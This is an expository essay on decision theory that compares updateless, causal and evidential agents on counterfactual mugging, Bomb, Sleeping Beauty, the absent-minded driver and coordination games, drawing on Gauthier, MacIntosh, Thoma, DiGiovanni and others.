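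Gauthier argued in 1984 that the leader can rationally both intend to retaliate and do so. He reasoned that forming the intention is rational because it reduces the expected harm, and that retaliating must be rational too because nobody can rationally intend an irrational act. The philosopher Mark Vorobej drew the opposite conclusion from Gauthier's own standard, by which an act is rational when it expresses the best disposition to have. Vorobej argued that after an attack the best disposition is not to retaliate, so retaliating is irrational, and so is intending to retaliate.

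MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, considers what Gauthier could say in reply:

- The leader already took the possibility of failure into account when forming the intention, and would be counting it twice by reconsidering now. MacIntosh answers that the leader's situation has changed, because the intention could still prevent an attack then and cannot now.
- A rational agent judges its acts by the disposition it has adopted and not by its present preferences. MacIntosh asks why it should use that disposition. Gauthier's test was whether having the disposition serves the agent's ends, and after the attack this one fails the test.
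- Retaliation must be rational, or else a rational leader could not deter anyone. According to MacIntosh, this shows only that it would be useful if retaliation were rational.

Gauthier also suggested in correspondence that an agent who would drop a commitment once it had served its purpose does not have the most advantageous way of deliberating, because others would know that its commitments were empty. MacIntosh agrees, but does not think Gauthier has described a way of deliberating that avoids the problem. As long as the agent's dispositions are judged by its original desires, a different disposition will serve those desires better once other people have acted.

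An updateless theorist can avoid Vorobej's objection by saying that the leader never chooses a disposition again after the attack. The leader would evaluate policies using only the prior, and on the prior a policy of retaliating still looks best. But MacIntosh can then repeat his second answer and ask why the leader should keep using the prior.

### Gauthier's retreat

By 1994, Gauthier had given up his defence of retaliation. MacIntosh's *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* describes the rule he adopted instead. Under this rule, an agent should keep a commitment only if keeping it leaves the agent better off than if it had never made the commitment. It also should not make a commitment that it might later have to keep at a loss, compared with never having made it. Gauthier called acceptable commitments assurances and the others threats.

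This rule separates two cases that updateless theories treat alike. Parfit's hitchhiker should pay the driver, because paying still leaves him better off than if he had made no sincere promise and died in the desert. Someone committed to paying Omega should refuse on tails, because paying leaves them $100 poorer than if they had never made the commitment, which makes the commitment a threat in Gauthier's sense. The rule even forbids making the commitment before the toss, when it would have an expected value of $4,950.

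MacIntosh objects that Gauthier's later rule is too cautious. Suppose the other player in a prisoner's dilemma will cooperate with a probability of 80% if you guarantee to cooperate afterwards, and will defect if you don't. Your expected payoff is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 with the guarantee and 1 without it. The rule still forbids the guarantee, because in one case out of five you would get 0 and be worse off than if you had never given it. MacIntosh points out that someone who keeps an assurance also passes up a better option. That person has at least gained from giving the assurance, but MacIntosh doubts that this is a difference of principle.

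He also thinks the later rule contradicts itself. Suppose the leader could arrange to be brainwashed into wanting to retaliate after an attack. This would greatly reduce the expected harm, so the rule recommends it, but it would also give the leader an intention that the rule forbids. The contradiction is doubtful, since the rule could be applied using the brainwashed leader's new desire to retaliate. The example does show that even a theory that forbids threats may allow someone to come to want to carry them out.

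### Changing what one wants

MacIntosh thinks the leader should adopt new preferences. The leader starts out wanting as little harm as possible, and can best satisfy this preference by replacing it with a preference for as little harm as possible unless the enemy attacks, and for retaliation if it does. The leader can then sincerely intend to retaliate. If the enemy attacks, the leader will most want to retaliate, so retaliating will be rational under ordinary maximization.

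Kavka and the philosopher David Lewis had rejected a similar proposal because a leader who acquired a wish to retaliate might still have stronger reasons not to. MacIntosh replies that the leader must change their whole ordering of preferences. With the numbers above, the leader must value retaliating after an attack more than avoiding another 100 units of harm.

Unlike the useful disposition, a new preference does not lapse after it has influenced the enemy. After the attack, the leader wants to retaliate and so has no reason to go back to the old preference, which would prevent retaliation. MacIntosh can think of only odd exceptions, such as a stranger who offers to retaliate on the leader's behalf if the leader becomes a pacifist.

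MacIntosh thinks it can be rational to satisfy a preference by giving it up. He imagines being offered something he badly wants on condition that he comes to want very much not to have it. Accepting can be rational, on his view, because a preference is satisfied when the thing preferred comes about, whether or not the person still wants it or enjoys it. People who make wills, for example, know they will not be there to see their families inherit. Accepting would make no sense if what he wanted was to *enjoy* having the thing.

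The same reasoning applies to Omega if the person hears about the bet before the toss. Someone who wants money then has reason to acquire a preference for paying on tails that outweighs their wish to keep the $100. Omega will predict that they would pay, and if the coin lands tails they will pay because they want to. On MacIntosh's view, rationally committing to the policy here is the same thing as changing one's preferences.

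But in Nesov's version, the person first hears of the bet after the coin has landed tails. Acquiring the new preference would then cost them $100 and bring them nothing, so MacIntosh's theory gives them no reason to acquire it. They will pay only if they already have a suitable preference, perhaps because they long ago expected to meet predictors of this kind. An updateless agent pays without any such history. The theories differ here because MacIntosh's uses the preferences and information the person has when deciding whether to change, while the updateless theory uses the prior.

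### Best by whose standards?

Johanna Thoma questions whether an argument like Gauthier's applies at all when an agent's preferences change. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) describes someone who likes to watch television during a coffee break. At the start they prefer one episode to none, and none to two. After one episode they prefer two. Later they are back to wishing they had watched only one. If they foresee all this and always act on their current preferences, they will watch nothing, even though at every moment they prefer one episode to none.

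Gauthier holds that the viewer should follow the best way of deliberating, and Thoma asks which preferences determine what is best. The viewer's preferences at the start of the break favor a way of deliberating that makes them stop after one episode, but their preferences after that episode favor one that lets them continue. A tempted viewer may still want to resist temptation on other days, as Gauthier noted, but will prefer a rule that makes an exception for today.

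Thoma finds McClennen's appeal to cooperation between a person's earlier and later selves no more convincing. If they are separate agents, the later self never agreed to anything. It is in the position of a farmer who comes back from a rest to find that a neighbour has finished the harvest unasked, hoping for help in return. If they are one agent, that agent has changed its mind, and keeping the resolution is like insisting on helping a neighbour who no longer wants help.

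Thoma accepts that the tempted viewer's momentary preferences often misrepresent what they really want, but thinks this makes the special arguments unnecessary. If the viewer's underlying desires favour one episode throughout, stopping is the best way to satisfy them. If those desires shift too, the original problem returns. Thoma allows one exception, in which a person's desires fit several rankings equally well and a policy of sticking to one ranking avoids a result that is worse on all of them.

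This argument does not carry over directly to counterfactual mugging. Someone who wants only money wants it just as much after the toss. Their preferences among outcomes stay the same, so the question of which set to use does not arise. The same is true of two farmers in an example of David Hume's, which Thoma contrasts with temptation. Each farmer would benefit from the other's help at harvest, and neither's preferences change. Thoma does not decide whether Gauthier's argument succeeds for the farmers.

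The stability of the payer's preferences does not make a special theory unnecessary either. The viewer's stable desires are a reason to stop after one episode, but the payer's stable desire for money is a reason to refuse once the coin has landed tails.

A similar dilemma arises if we ask about probabilities instead of preferences. If the standard is expected utility by the person's present probabilities, it changes when the coin lands, and we cannot show that paying is best by their present lights. If the standard is a whole-prior preference, it stays the same, and paying satisfies it. A policy follower without such a preference must therefore explain why the old probabilities should still govern the choice. Thoma's argument does not rule out such an explanation, but it shows that appealing to what is best "by the agent's own lights" will not settle the matter.

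Some philosophers think that having made a decision can itself explain why it is rational to keep it. Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, imagines a modern Ulysses who decides on his way home not to join his friends at a bar, although he expects to want to when they call to him. Verbeek thinks the decision makes it rational to walk past, because Ulysses has reason to distrust his later judgment. An 11-year-old boy who expects to become interested in girls has no such reason, and should not resolve to avoid them for life. The person who has seen tails is more like the boy, because they have learned a fact about the coin and nothing has impaired their judgment. Verbeek's defence of keeping decisions therefore gives little support to paying Omega.

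### The bomb in the left box

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Will MacAskill attacks the theory with a case called Bomb. A slightly altered version appears in Elias Schmied's post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*. The last person in the universe must take one of two transparent boxes. The right box contains a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up. The left box contains a live bomb that will burn them to death. A predictor, now long dead, put the live bomb there only if it predicted that the person would take the right box on seeing it, and otherwise left that box empty. The predictor makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases.

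Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box, even though the person in the story can see the bomb in it. Suppose that the cleaning is as bad as losing $100 and that burning to death is as bad as losing $1 trillion. A person whose policy is to take the right box will almost certainly have to clean, and so loses about $100, while one whose policy is to take the left box will almost certainly find it empty. The tiny risk of burning to death under the second policy is an expected loss of a trillionth of a dollar.

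*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* reports MacAskill's objection that the theory violates "guaranteed payoffs", the principle that people who are certain what each option will bring should take the best one. Paying Omega $100 on tails also violates this principle, but in Bomb the violation leads to a painful death.

Defenders of the theory usually return to the link between the agent's decision procedure and the prediction, as *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* does. This link explains why taking the left box is the better policy, but a critic can accept that and still ask why someone looking at a live bomb should follow the policy when it will kill them.

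A person who cared enough about their counterfactual selves would have a reason to keep the commitment. Schmied reports that defenders sometimes describe the person as saving nearly a trillion trillion other versions of themselves from having to clean. If those versions existed, dying for them might be noble. Someone who cared about them as much as if they existed would not violate the principle of guaranteed payoffs, because the benefit to those versions would be part of the payoff from taking the left box. The simple translation into sympathy weights does not strictly apply, since the person's policy affects whether they see a bomb at all, but the case still shows how extreme the preference would have to be.

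### Good for designers, bad for agents

A critic of these recommendations can accept that it would be good to be the kind of agent that follows them. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and set out his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*, has pointed out that a designer could give an agent different values instead of a different decision theory. Suppose that two causal agents play the prisoner's dilemma, and that each values the other's payoff as much as its own. Adding the two payoffs together gives:

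| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 3 |
| Defect | 3 | 2 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does, so both cooperate and each gets its original payoff of 2. Their success does not show that causal decision theory is wrong about what selfish agents should do. By the same reasoning, updateless agents' greater wealth does not prove that their theory of rational choice is correct.

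Agents with values this simple cooperate even with selfish players who exploit them, which a designer would need to fix. MacIntosh's conditional preference avoids this problem because it leads people to cooperate only with those who share it. An agent built to pay Omega would also need sympathies that depend on the odds of the coin. The designer's two methods are therefore equally good only if the values can be made as discriminating as the policy.

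### Time-slice rationality

Anthony DiGiovanni bases a similar criticism on time-slice rationality, an idea Brian Hedden set out in 2015. On this view, a person now and the same person later are separate decision-makers, even if they have the same values. The later one has no duty to avoid a sequence of acts that leaves both worse off, because it chooses only its own act, on its own evidence.

DiGiovanni distinguishes binding one's later self from intending that it do something. If the earlier self can bind the later one, it should, and no updateless theory is needed to explain why. But an intention does not oblige the later self to act, just as supporting a social norm does not oblige other people to follow it.

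DiGiovanni answers the objection that people carry out unwelcome intentions all the time by arguing that, in everyday cases, something usually makes the act attractive when the time comes. Someone who has talked themselves into going to the gym would by then rather exercise than turn back, and someone who has promised to keep a secret doesn't want to tell it because of their conscience. These examples support MacIntosh, since in each the earlier decision works by affecting what the person later wants. DiGiovanni finds it hard to imagine talking oneself into feeling worse about taking both boxes when their contents are visible.

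Joe Carlsmith has asked why the hitchhiker should want an elaborate device that would blow off their arm if they didn't pay, when they could just pay. In reply, DiGiovanni imagines that the hitchhiker's mother, who values their life as much as they do, meets them and the driver in the city. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to, since her child is already safe. On the time-slice view, the hitchhiker who has reached the city is in the same position as the mother.

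DiGiovanni grants that it might be useful to convince oneself in advance that updateless choice is rational. But this can justify paying only if an earlier self stood to gain from the conviction, and some applications of updateless theories involve no such self. For example, nobody has an earlier self who did not yet know whether they would exist. People may also mistake an intention for a real commitment, and then give up money without having influenced the predictor.

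The time-slice view assumes that each choice should be judged from the perspective of the self that makes it. DiGiovanni accuses updateless theorists of begging the question when they use the prior instead, but those theorists can make the same complaint about using only current evidence. DiGiovanni's stronger point is that an unbound later self that wants only the money in front of it will not be motivated by the fact that an earlier self had different evidence.

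### Loyalty to a past self

In a post, Schmied tries to keep the updateless recommendations while accepting the critics' use of the word "rational". Schmied asks readers to make a "great commitment" now to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. Someone who has made it will refuse to pay a blackmailer who makes threats only when he predicts payment, pay the driver after reaching the city, and take the left box in Bomb. Schmied calls the study of what this commitment covers "commitment theory". It is about how we should "force our future selves to be irrational", whereas decision theory is about which choices are rational.

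Schmied offers this position as a way for people with more conventional views to accept the recommendations, though it is not quite his own. He thinks it eventually runs into metaphysical questions about which worlds are real. When a commenter remarked that it can be rational to adopt a decision procedure that produces irrational acts, Schmied replied that he thinks the seemingly irrational act is correct.

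Schmied describes making the great commitment as tautologically good. This is less obvious than it sounds, because being able to bind oneself can make one worse off. Schwarz gives a two-stage example in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*. In the first stage, a causal agent faces two boxes, one transparent and empty, the other opaque. The opaque box contains $100 if a predictor foresaw that the agent would choose to take only that box. The agent can take the opaque box, take both boxes, or toss a coin to decide. In the second stage, the agent bets on whether the prediction matched the number of boxes it took. A bet on a match wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on a mismatch wins $75 or loses $25. The predictor can foresee the agent's choices but not how the coin lands.

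If the agent makes its choices one at a time, it can take one box and bet on a match, for a total of $125. If it has to choose a complete plan, it cannot settle on this one, because it would then expect to find $100 in the box and would prefer to take both boxes and bet on a mismatch for $175. The only plan it can settle on is to toss the coin and bet on a mismatch, which is worth $75 on average. An evidential agent would bind itself to the $125 plan. So whether the ability to commit helps an agent depends partly on how it chooses its commitments.

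Schmied's account of how the great commitment works fits both sides of MacIntosh's dilemma. In a monologue, the person facing the bomb lunges for the right box, but something stops their hand, which sounds like a mechanism. The person also says that they would hate themselves for betraying their past self and finds honour in staying loyal, and this sounds like a very strong preference. If loyalty matters more to them than their life, taking the left box is ordinary maximization, and Schmied has no need to call it irrational.

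We could tell whether the commitment is only a mechanism or a new preference by offering the person a pill that removes it just before they choose. Someone held back only by a mechanism would take the pill and then take the right box, but someone who valued loyalty for its own sake would refuse the pill, much as MacIntosh's leader would refuse to go back to wanting only to minimise harm. Most of what Schmied says about honour and betrayal suggests that the person would refuse, and so that the great commitment gives them a new preference.

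That preference would be loyalty to a past self who really existed, or to what that self would have wanted, rather than sympathy for a counterfactual self. The strength of this loyalty also does not need to vary with the odds of Omega's coin, because those odds already affect what the past self would have committed to. Being loyal only has to be worth more to the person than the $100. If heads had a probability of one in two hundred, the past self would not have committed to paying, so the person would keep the money without being disloyal.

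## What caring about counterfactual selves does not supply

Suppose the person facing Omega comes to care about their counterfactual self with exactly the weight the translation requires. They now want what an updateless agent wants, but they may not act as it does, because their choice also depends on whether they think their act makes any difference to that self, and sometimes on what they think that self will do.

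### Caring without influence

Suppose a causal agent, who considers only what an act causes, has seen a fair coin land tails and cares about the counterfactual self who saw heads exactly as much as about themselves. Omega has already made its prediction, and handing over $100 on tails will not cause any payment on heads. The counterfactual self fares equally well either way, so the agent keeps the money.

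The table gives the value of paying compared with refusing, for a perfect predictor:

| | Counts only what paying causes | Lets Omega's prediction vary with the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Cares only about the self who saw tails | −$100 | −$100 |
| Cares equally about the heads-self | −$100 | +$9,900 |

More generally, if *s* is the sympathy weight and *d* is the amount by which the agent thinks paying raises the chance of a reward on heads, paying is worth

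−$100 + *s* × *d* × $10,000

For a causal agent *d* is zero, and no amount of sympathy can make up for that, because the two factors are multiplied.

Demski and Fox describe a version in which Omega scans the agent to make a copy for its prediction, then asks for a decision before revealing how the coin landed. A causal agent still gives heads a probability of one half and has not stopped caring about anyone. It refuses because its decision can't affect the past scan, and committing to pay would cost it $50 on average. Restoring a causal agent's concern for the heads world therefore removes only one of its two separate reasons to refuse on tails.

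The translation avoids this problem only by assuming that the payoff on heads depends on the act on tails. Under that assumption, the tails world has a utility of $9,900 if the agent pays, which is enough to make even a causal agent pay. If we had held Omega's prediction fixed, the same sympathy would have produced a utility function that favours refusing. The translation therefore takes both a prior and a view about what depends on what from the updateless description.

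A causal agent would also pay if it simply wanted to pay. MacIntosh recommends this preference to people who hear of the bet in time. It is a preference for an act, and the agent could have it without caring about any counterfactual self.

### Two selves with the same aim

Suppose the agent also has the right view of dependence and plays the kind of game that could defeat Dai's first algorithm. The agent sees a coin land and chooses A or B. Whichever way the coin lands, the agent receives 10 if it would choose A on both results, 1 if it would choose B on both, and nothing otherwise.

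Each self has whole-prior preferences, so the two of them want exactly the same thing. But suppose that the tails-self expects the heads-self to choose B. Choosing A would then yield 0 in both worlds and choosing B would yield 1, so the tails-self chooses B. The heads-self expects B as well and reasons in the same way. Both expectations are correct, and neither self could do better by changing its own choice alone. Game theorists call such a pattern a Nash equilibrium. An agent that compares whole policies cannot get stuck like this:

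| Policy | Expected utility under the prior |
|---|---|
| A on heads, A on tails | 10 |
| B on heads, B on tails | 1 |
| A on one result, B on the other | 0 |

Stronger sympathy would not help the two selves coordinate on A. If each adds *s* times the other's payoff to its own, each gets 10(1 + *s*) when both choose A, 1 + *s* when both choose B, and 0 when they choose differently, so B is still the best response to B. A different expectation about the other's choice would help. A self that thinks the other will choose A with probability *p* values A at 10*p* and B at 1 − *p*, so it chooses A whenever *p* is above 1/11, but its preferences do not determine *p*.

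This game is known as Hi-Lo. The economist Michael Bacharach argued that we can solve it by changing the unit of agency, but not by changing the players' payoffs, since they already agree about which result is best. Each player would ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?", and then do their part. An updateless agent reasons like a member of such a team, whose other members are the selves it might have been.

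Team decision theory, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed for organisations, also deals with people who share a goal but have different information. It looks for the set of rules that is best for the whole team. A set can fall short of this even if each member is responding as well as possible to the others. Computer scientists often model such a team as one forgetful person. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents several teammates who cannot communicate as a single "meta-player" that forgets at one move what it knew at another.

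In Dai's own 2010 example, Omega copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and gives each $10 if one chooses A and the other chooses B. Dai's original algorithm, on finding that it is copy 1, compares A with B. Both outputs earn nothing if it assumes that copy 2 will match it, and both earn $10 if it assumes that copy 2 will do the opposite, so it may as well return A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also returns A, so neither is paid. The repaired algorithm uses a fixed rule to pick one of the two policies that earn $10, and follows it.

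One reader objected that the original algorithm could also succeed if its programmer gave it the right expectations about the other copy. Another replied that this was cheating, because the programmer would have chosen the strategies in advance. Both have a point, because the right expectations are enough but an agent needs some way of arriving at them, and choosing a policy provides one.

It does so only because both copies run the same program and so break the tie the same way. Dai doubted that reasoning about logical connections between agents would always produce a good and fair result when their programs and preferences differ.

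A defender of the preference view can reply that because the two selves belong to one agent, each may treat its own choice as evidence about the other's. In the Hi-Lo game, let *a* be the probability that the other self chooses A if this one does, and *b* the probability that it chooses B if this one does. Then A is worth 10*a* and B is worth *b*. If this self is 95% sure that the other will choose B and sees no connection between their choices, then *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.95, so it chooses B. If it thinks that choosing A would raise the chance of the other choosing A from 5% to just 10%, it chooses A.

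An evidential agent with whole-prior preferences will therefore usually do well in Hi-Lo. But this is because it believes that the two choices are connected, and its preferences again do not supply that belief. The belief is also less useful in Dai's game, where the copies need to act differently. Copy 1 may be certain that copy 2 reasons exactly as it does and still not know which of them should choose A. It could suppose that they will both follow whichever policy it settles on, but it would then be choosing a policy.

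### Counting the evidence twice

Updating can also lead an evidential agent that cares about its other selves to choose badly. In Christiano's calculator bet, the agent initially thinks a mathematical statement is equally likely to be true or false. A calculator that is right 99% of the time then reports that the statement is true. The agent may take a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. An ordinary gambler would refuse, since the bet's expected value is 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01.

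Suppose, however, that the universe is big enough to contain *N* copies of the agent. Each has its own calculator, and those whose calculators report "true" receive the same offer. The agent cares about the total that all of them win, and knows that every copy who sees "true" will choose as it does. If the statement is true, 0.99*N* copies see this report, and by betting they win $0.99*N* between them. If it is false, 0.01*N* copies see the report and lose $10*N*. Having already raised its probability for the statement to 0.99, the agent values betting at

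0.99 × $0.99*N* − 0.01 × $10*N* = +$0.88*N*

and accepts.

The agent has used the calculator's report twice, once to revise its probability and again to count the copies that would have seen it. It bets as if two independent calculators had agreed, and would risk up to $9,801 to win $1, although an ordinary gambler would risk no more than $99. If it had left the probability at one half, it would have valued betting at

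½ × $0.99*N* − ½ × $10*N* = −$4.505*N*

and refused. Only half of the copies can be expected to see "true", so this is a loss of $9.01 for each copy that bets, which is the ordinary gambler's figure.

A selfish agent with the same beliefs would have refused the bet, because it would count only its own winnings. The agent accepted a bad bet because it also cared about the other copies. These copies really exist, unlike the self for whose sake a payer gives Omega $100, but the example shows that adding concern for other selves to an agent that updates is not enough to make it behave updatelessly. The translation avoids double counting because its sympathy weights restore each excluded world exactly once, in proportion to its prior probability.

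Christiano concluded that evidential agents should not update before they calculate expected utility. On his view, updating describes what happens inside the calculation, where worlds with more copies in the agent's position automatically count for more. A reader's variant of the bet supports this view. In it, the copies who see "false" also bet, at the same odds, that the statement is false. Whether or not the statement is true, 0.99*N* copies win $1 and 0.01*N* lose $1,000, for a total of −$9.01*N*. The agent refuses even if it updates, because the number of copies that bet no longer depends on whether the statement is true.

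DiGiovanni's view that beliefs should not be adjusted to suit a decision theory is a fair defence of the 99% belief. But it gives an agent that cares about the total no reason to prefer a policy that the agent expects, under its prior, to lose money.

The Sleeping Beauty problem, in which Beauty wakes once on heads and twice on tails, shows which beliefs suit which kind of agent. On each waking, "halfers" give heads a probability of one half and "thirders" give it one third. Suppose that at every waking Beauty can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails, and that she wants as much money as possible in total. The most she will pay depends on both her beliefs and her decision theory:

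| | Halfer | Thirder |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: counts only the present ticket | $0.50 | $0.67 |
| Evidential: counts both tickets on tails | $0.67 | $0.80 |

If Sleeping Beauty chose a policy before going to sleep, she would buy tickets at any price below $0.67, since on average she would win ½ × 2 × (1 − price) and lose ½ × price. Causal thirders and evidential halfers act as this policy requires. Evidential thirders make the same mistake as the agent with the calculator.

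Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, notes that evidential halfers and causal thirders generally make the same decisions, so we cannot infer Beauty's beliefs or her decision theory from her choices alone. According to Vincent Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, when Beauty's total payoff is the sum of what she earns at each waking, a causal thirder always maximizes her expected total under the prior, but a causal halfer sometimes does not.

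### The absent-minded driver

In Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's absent-minded driver problem, from 1997, a driver's route has two intersections that look exactly alike, and at the second he will not remember having passed the first. Leaving the road at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. These payoffs cannot be calculated by giving each decision a separate value and adding the values together.

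Since he cannot tell the intersections apart, his only possible policy is to continue with some probability *p* at each. The value of this policy is

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

Always leaving is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. The best policy is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3.

The puzzle is whether the driver should keep to his plan when he reaches an intersection. Suppose he had planned always to continue. At an intersection, he would think it equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving would be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, more than the 1 he expects from his plan. He would then want to change his plan, even though he always knew he would reach an intersection. Battigalli (1997) and Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) stress that the driver's preferences stay the same, and Lambert and colleagues add that he receives no new information.

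With the best policy and suitable beliefs about where he is, however, a causal driver has no reason to change his mind. Let him continue with probability 2/3. On an average trip he then reaches the first intersection once and the second 2/3 of a time. If he reasons like a thirder and divides his confidence in proportion to these visits, he gives probability 3/5 to being at the first and 2/5 to being at the second. His options at this intersection have the following values, if he assumes that he will follow the policy at any other:

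- leave: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6
- continue: 3/5 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

The two acts look equally good to him, so he has no reason to depart from the policy. He also has no positive reason to continue with probability exactly 2/3, since any other mixture of the two would look just as good to him at that moment. Both that number and the beliefs he used to check it come from the plan.

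A driver who kept the thirder beliefs but assumed that he would make the same choice at every later intersection would again be double-counting. He could settle only on a 4/9 probability of continuing, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19 under the prior instead of 1.33.

The causal driver follows the best policy without acquiring any new preferences. He wants the trip to end well, both before he sets out and at either intersection. There is no other person whose welfare he has to adopt and no counterfactual self that he benefits at his own expense.

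### Best policies and other equilibria

In 2016, Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, gave a general version of this result for agents that may face many situations in succession but remember nothing from one to the next, so that each choice can depend only on the present observation. She proved that a causal thirder has no reason to deviate from any policy that is best by the prior. Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved much the same for forgetful agents like their driver.

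The driver's case shows why. As *p* increases, the value of his policy changes at the rate 4 − 6*p*. At an intersection, the causal thirder thinks continuing is worth (4 − 6*p*)/(1 + *p*) more than leaving, where 1 + *p* is the average number of intersections he reaches. These two figures always have the same sign. So if his policy is the best one, neither act looks better to him on the road, because otherwise he could improve the policy by making the better-looking act slightly more likely.

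This argument considers only small changes to a policy, and a policy that no small change would improve can still be a bad one. Suppose the driver instead gets 1 for leaving at the first intersection, 0 for leaving at the second and 2 for driving past both. He should always continue, which gets him 2. But if he expects always to leave, he will be sure that he is at the first intersection and that if he continued, he would leave at the second and get 0. So he leaves at the first and gets 1. Like the selves who both choose B, he wants the right thing and has accurate beliefs, but he gets only half of what he could have.

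Caspar Oesterheld and Conitzer extended the comparison to evidential agents with halfer beliefs. Such an agent assumes that if it changes its choice in one kind of situation, it will make the same change whenever it faces that kind of situation, but that its choices in other kinds will stay as they are. Every best policy is an equilibrium for this agent, and every equilibrium for this agent is also one for the causal thirder. Neither statement is true in reverse, as a small example shows in Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. A forgetful player's expected payoff is

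5 × P(left) × P(right) × P(X) + P(right) × P(Y)

Left and right are options in one kind of situation, along with a third option that earns nothing, and X and Y are options in another. Three policies stand out:

| Policy | Expected payoff | A causal thirder would keep to it | An evidential halfer would keep to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the third option, then X | 0 | Yes | No |
| Always right, then Y | 1 | Yes | Yes |
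| Left or right with equal probability, then X | 1.25 | Yes | Yes |

The causal thirder is stuck earning nothing in the first row because it would have to go left once and right once, and changing a single choice never earns anything. The evidential halfer can change both choices together, but in the second row it would also have to switch from Y to X, and that choice belongs to a different kind of situation.

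Tewolde and colleagues (2023) point out that we can read these evidential equilibria as Nash equilibria among several players with identical interests, one for each kind of situation. The heads-self and the tails-self in Hi-Lo are two such players. Seeing heads and seeing tails are different observations, so both selves choosing B is an equilibrium for the causal thirder and the evidential halfer alike. The two kinds of equilibrium are always the same when no situation can recur unnoticed within a single run. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) extends this result to games with several players.

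An agent may also have to settle for an equilibrium because it cannot work out the best policy. Finding the best policy for a forgetful agent is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. Tewolde and colleagues (2026) generated 61 test problems and found that a leading commercial solver could find the best policy only for tiny ones. Methods that look for causal equilibria worked on much larger problems, but the policies they find are not guaranteed to be the best.

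These theorems are about agents whose other selves are exact copies. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, extend them to predictors, which may be imperfect. In the usual form of Newcomb's problem, the large box is closed, and it holds $1,000,000 if the predictor foresaw that the person would leave the small one. A causal agent ordinarily takes both. Suppose it thinks it equally likely that it is the real person and that it is a simulation the predictor is running. Taking only the large box then fills it if the agent is the simulation and forgoes the $1,000 in the small box if it is real, an average advantage of

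½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

If the predictor is only 75% accurate, the agent can suppose that the predictor runs a simulation half the time and guesses at random otherwise. A thirder then assigns probability 1/3 to being the simulation and still takes one box.

Cooper and colleagues show that suitable beliefs about one's location make every best policy acceptable to a causal agent, as long as the predictor's response varies smoothly with the agent's probabilities of taking each action. If the response jumps at some threshold, there are cases where no reasonable beliefs about one's location make a best policy acceptable.

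Even with suitable beliefs, a causal agent may settle on the wrong policy. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who must decide twice, without remembering the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does and 0 if only Dorothea does. Theodora's chance of cooperating each time rises from 1/6 to 5/6 as Dorothea's own chance goes from 0 to 1. A causal Dorothea who thinks she may be a simulation in Theodora's mind has three policies that she would have no reason to leave:

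| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

Her best policy is to cooperate 88% of the time. But when she expects to cooperate 36% of the time, she is indifferent between the two acts, even though that is her worst policy.

We can apply the same approach to Omega. Suppose that when the coin lands heads, Omega makes its prediction by simulating the person being told that it landed tails. Someone who hears "tails" should then think they are equally likely to be the simulation or the real person. Paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, the same as under the prior, so a causal agent pays. But this agent is unsure how the coin landed, while the person in Nesov's bet is certain that it landed tails.

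The calculation also assumes that the simulation wants the real person to have the $10,000. All the equilibrium theorems make a similar assumption, because they give each complete course of events a single utility that every self shares. This is natural for the driver, who is one man on one trip, but it is a substantial assumption for copies, since a selfish simulation, like Christiano's selfish copies, would have no reason to pay for someone else's gain.

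## Cases that would tell the two apart

Someone who pays Omega on tails may be following the policy that looked best under their prior, acting out of sympathy for the self who would have seen heads, or just keeping a resolution. We can change the bet to find out which explanation fits. Consider four agents:

- **Whole-prior agent:** it believes that the coin landed tails but still weights the heads world by its prior probability.
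- **Fixed-weight agent:** it values a dollar for any counterfactual self at 90 cents, whatever the odds.
- **Resolute agent:** it updates and wants money only for itself, but carries out any resolution it has made.
- **Updateless agent:** it follows the best policy under its prior.

Assume all four agents value money in proportion to the amount and believe that Omega's prediction varies with their choice. The resolute agent learns of each bet in advance, unless the test rules this out, and makes whichever resolution looks best at that time.

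### Who receives the money

Demski divides the cases that favour updateless choice into two types. In "all-upside" cases, the agent that makes the choice is itself better off. One example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent is clever enough to work out the prediction before choosing. If it treats the prediction as settled, it will take both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves the large box empty. An agent that sticks to a policy of taking only the large box finds it full.

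In "mixed-upside" cases such as Nesov's bet, the gains go to possible selves that the agent no longer believes in, and the policy's value depends heavily on the prior. Demski thinks a decision theory could handle all-upside cases but not mixed-upside ones, and that any natural theory is unlikely to do the reverse.

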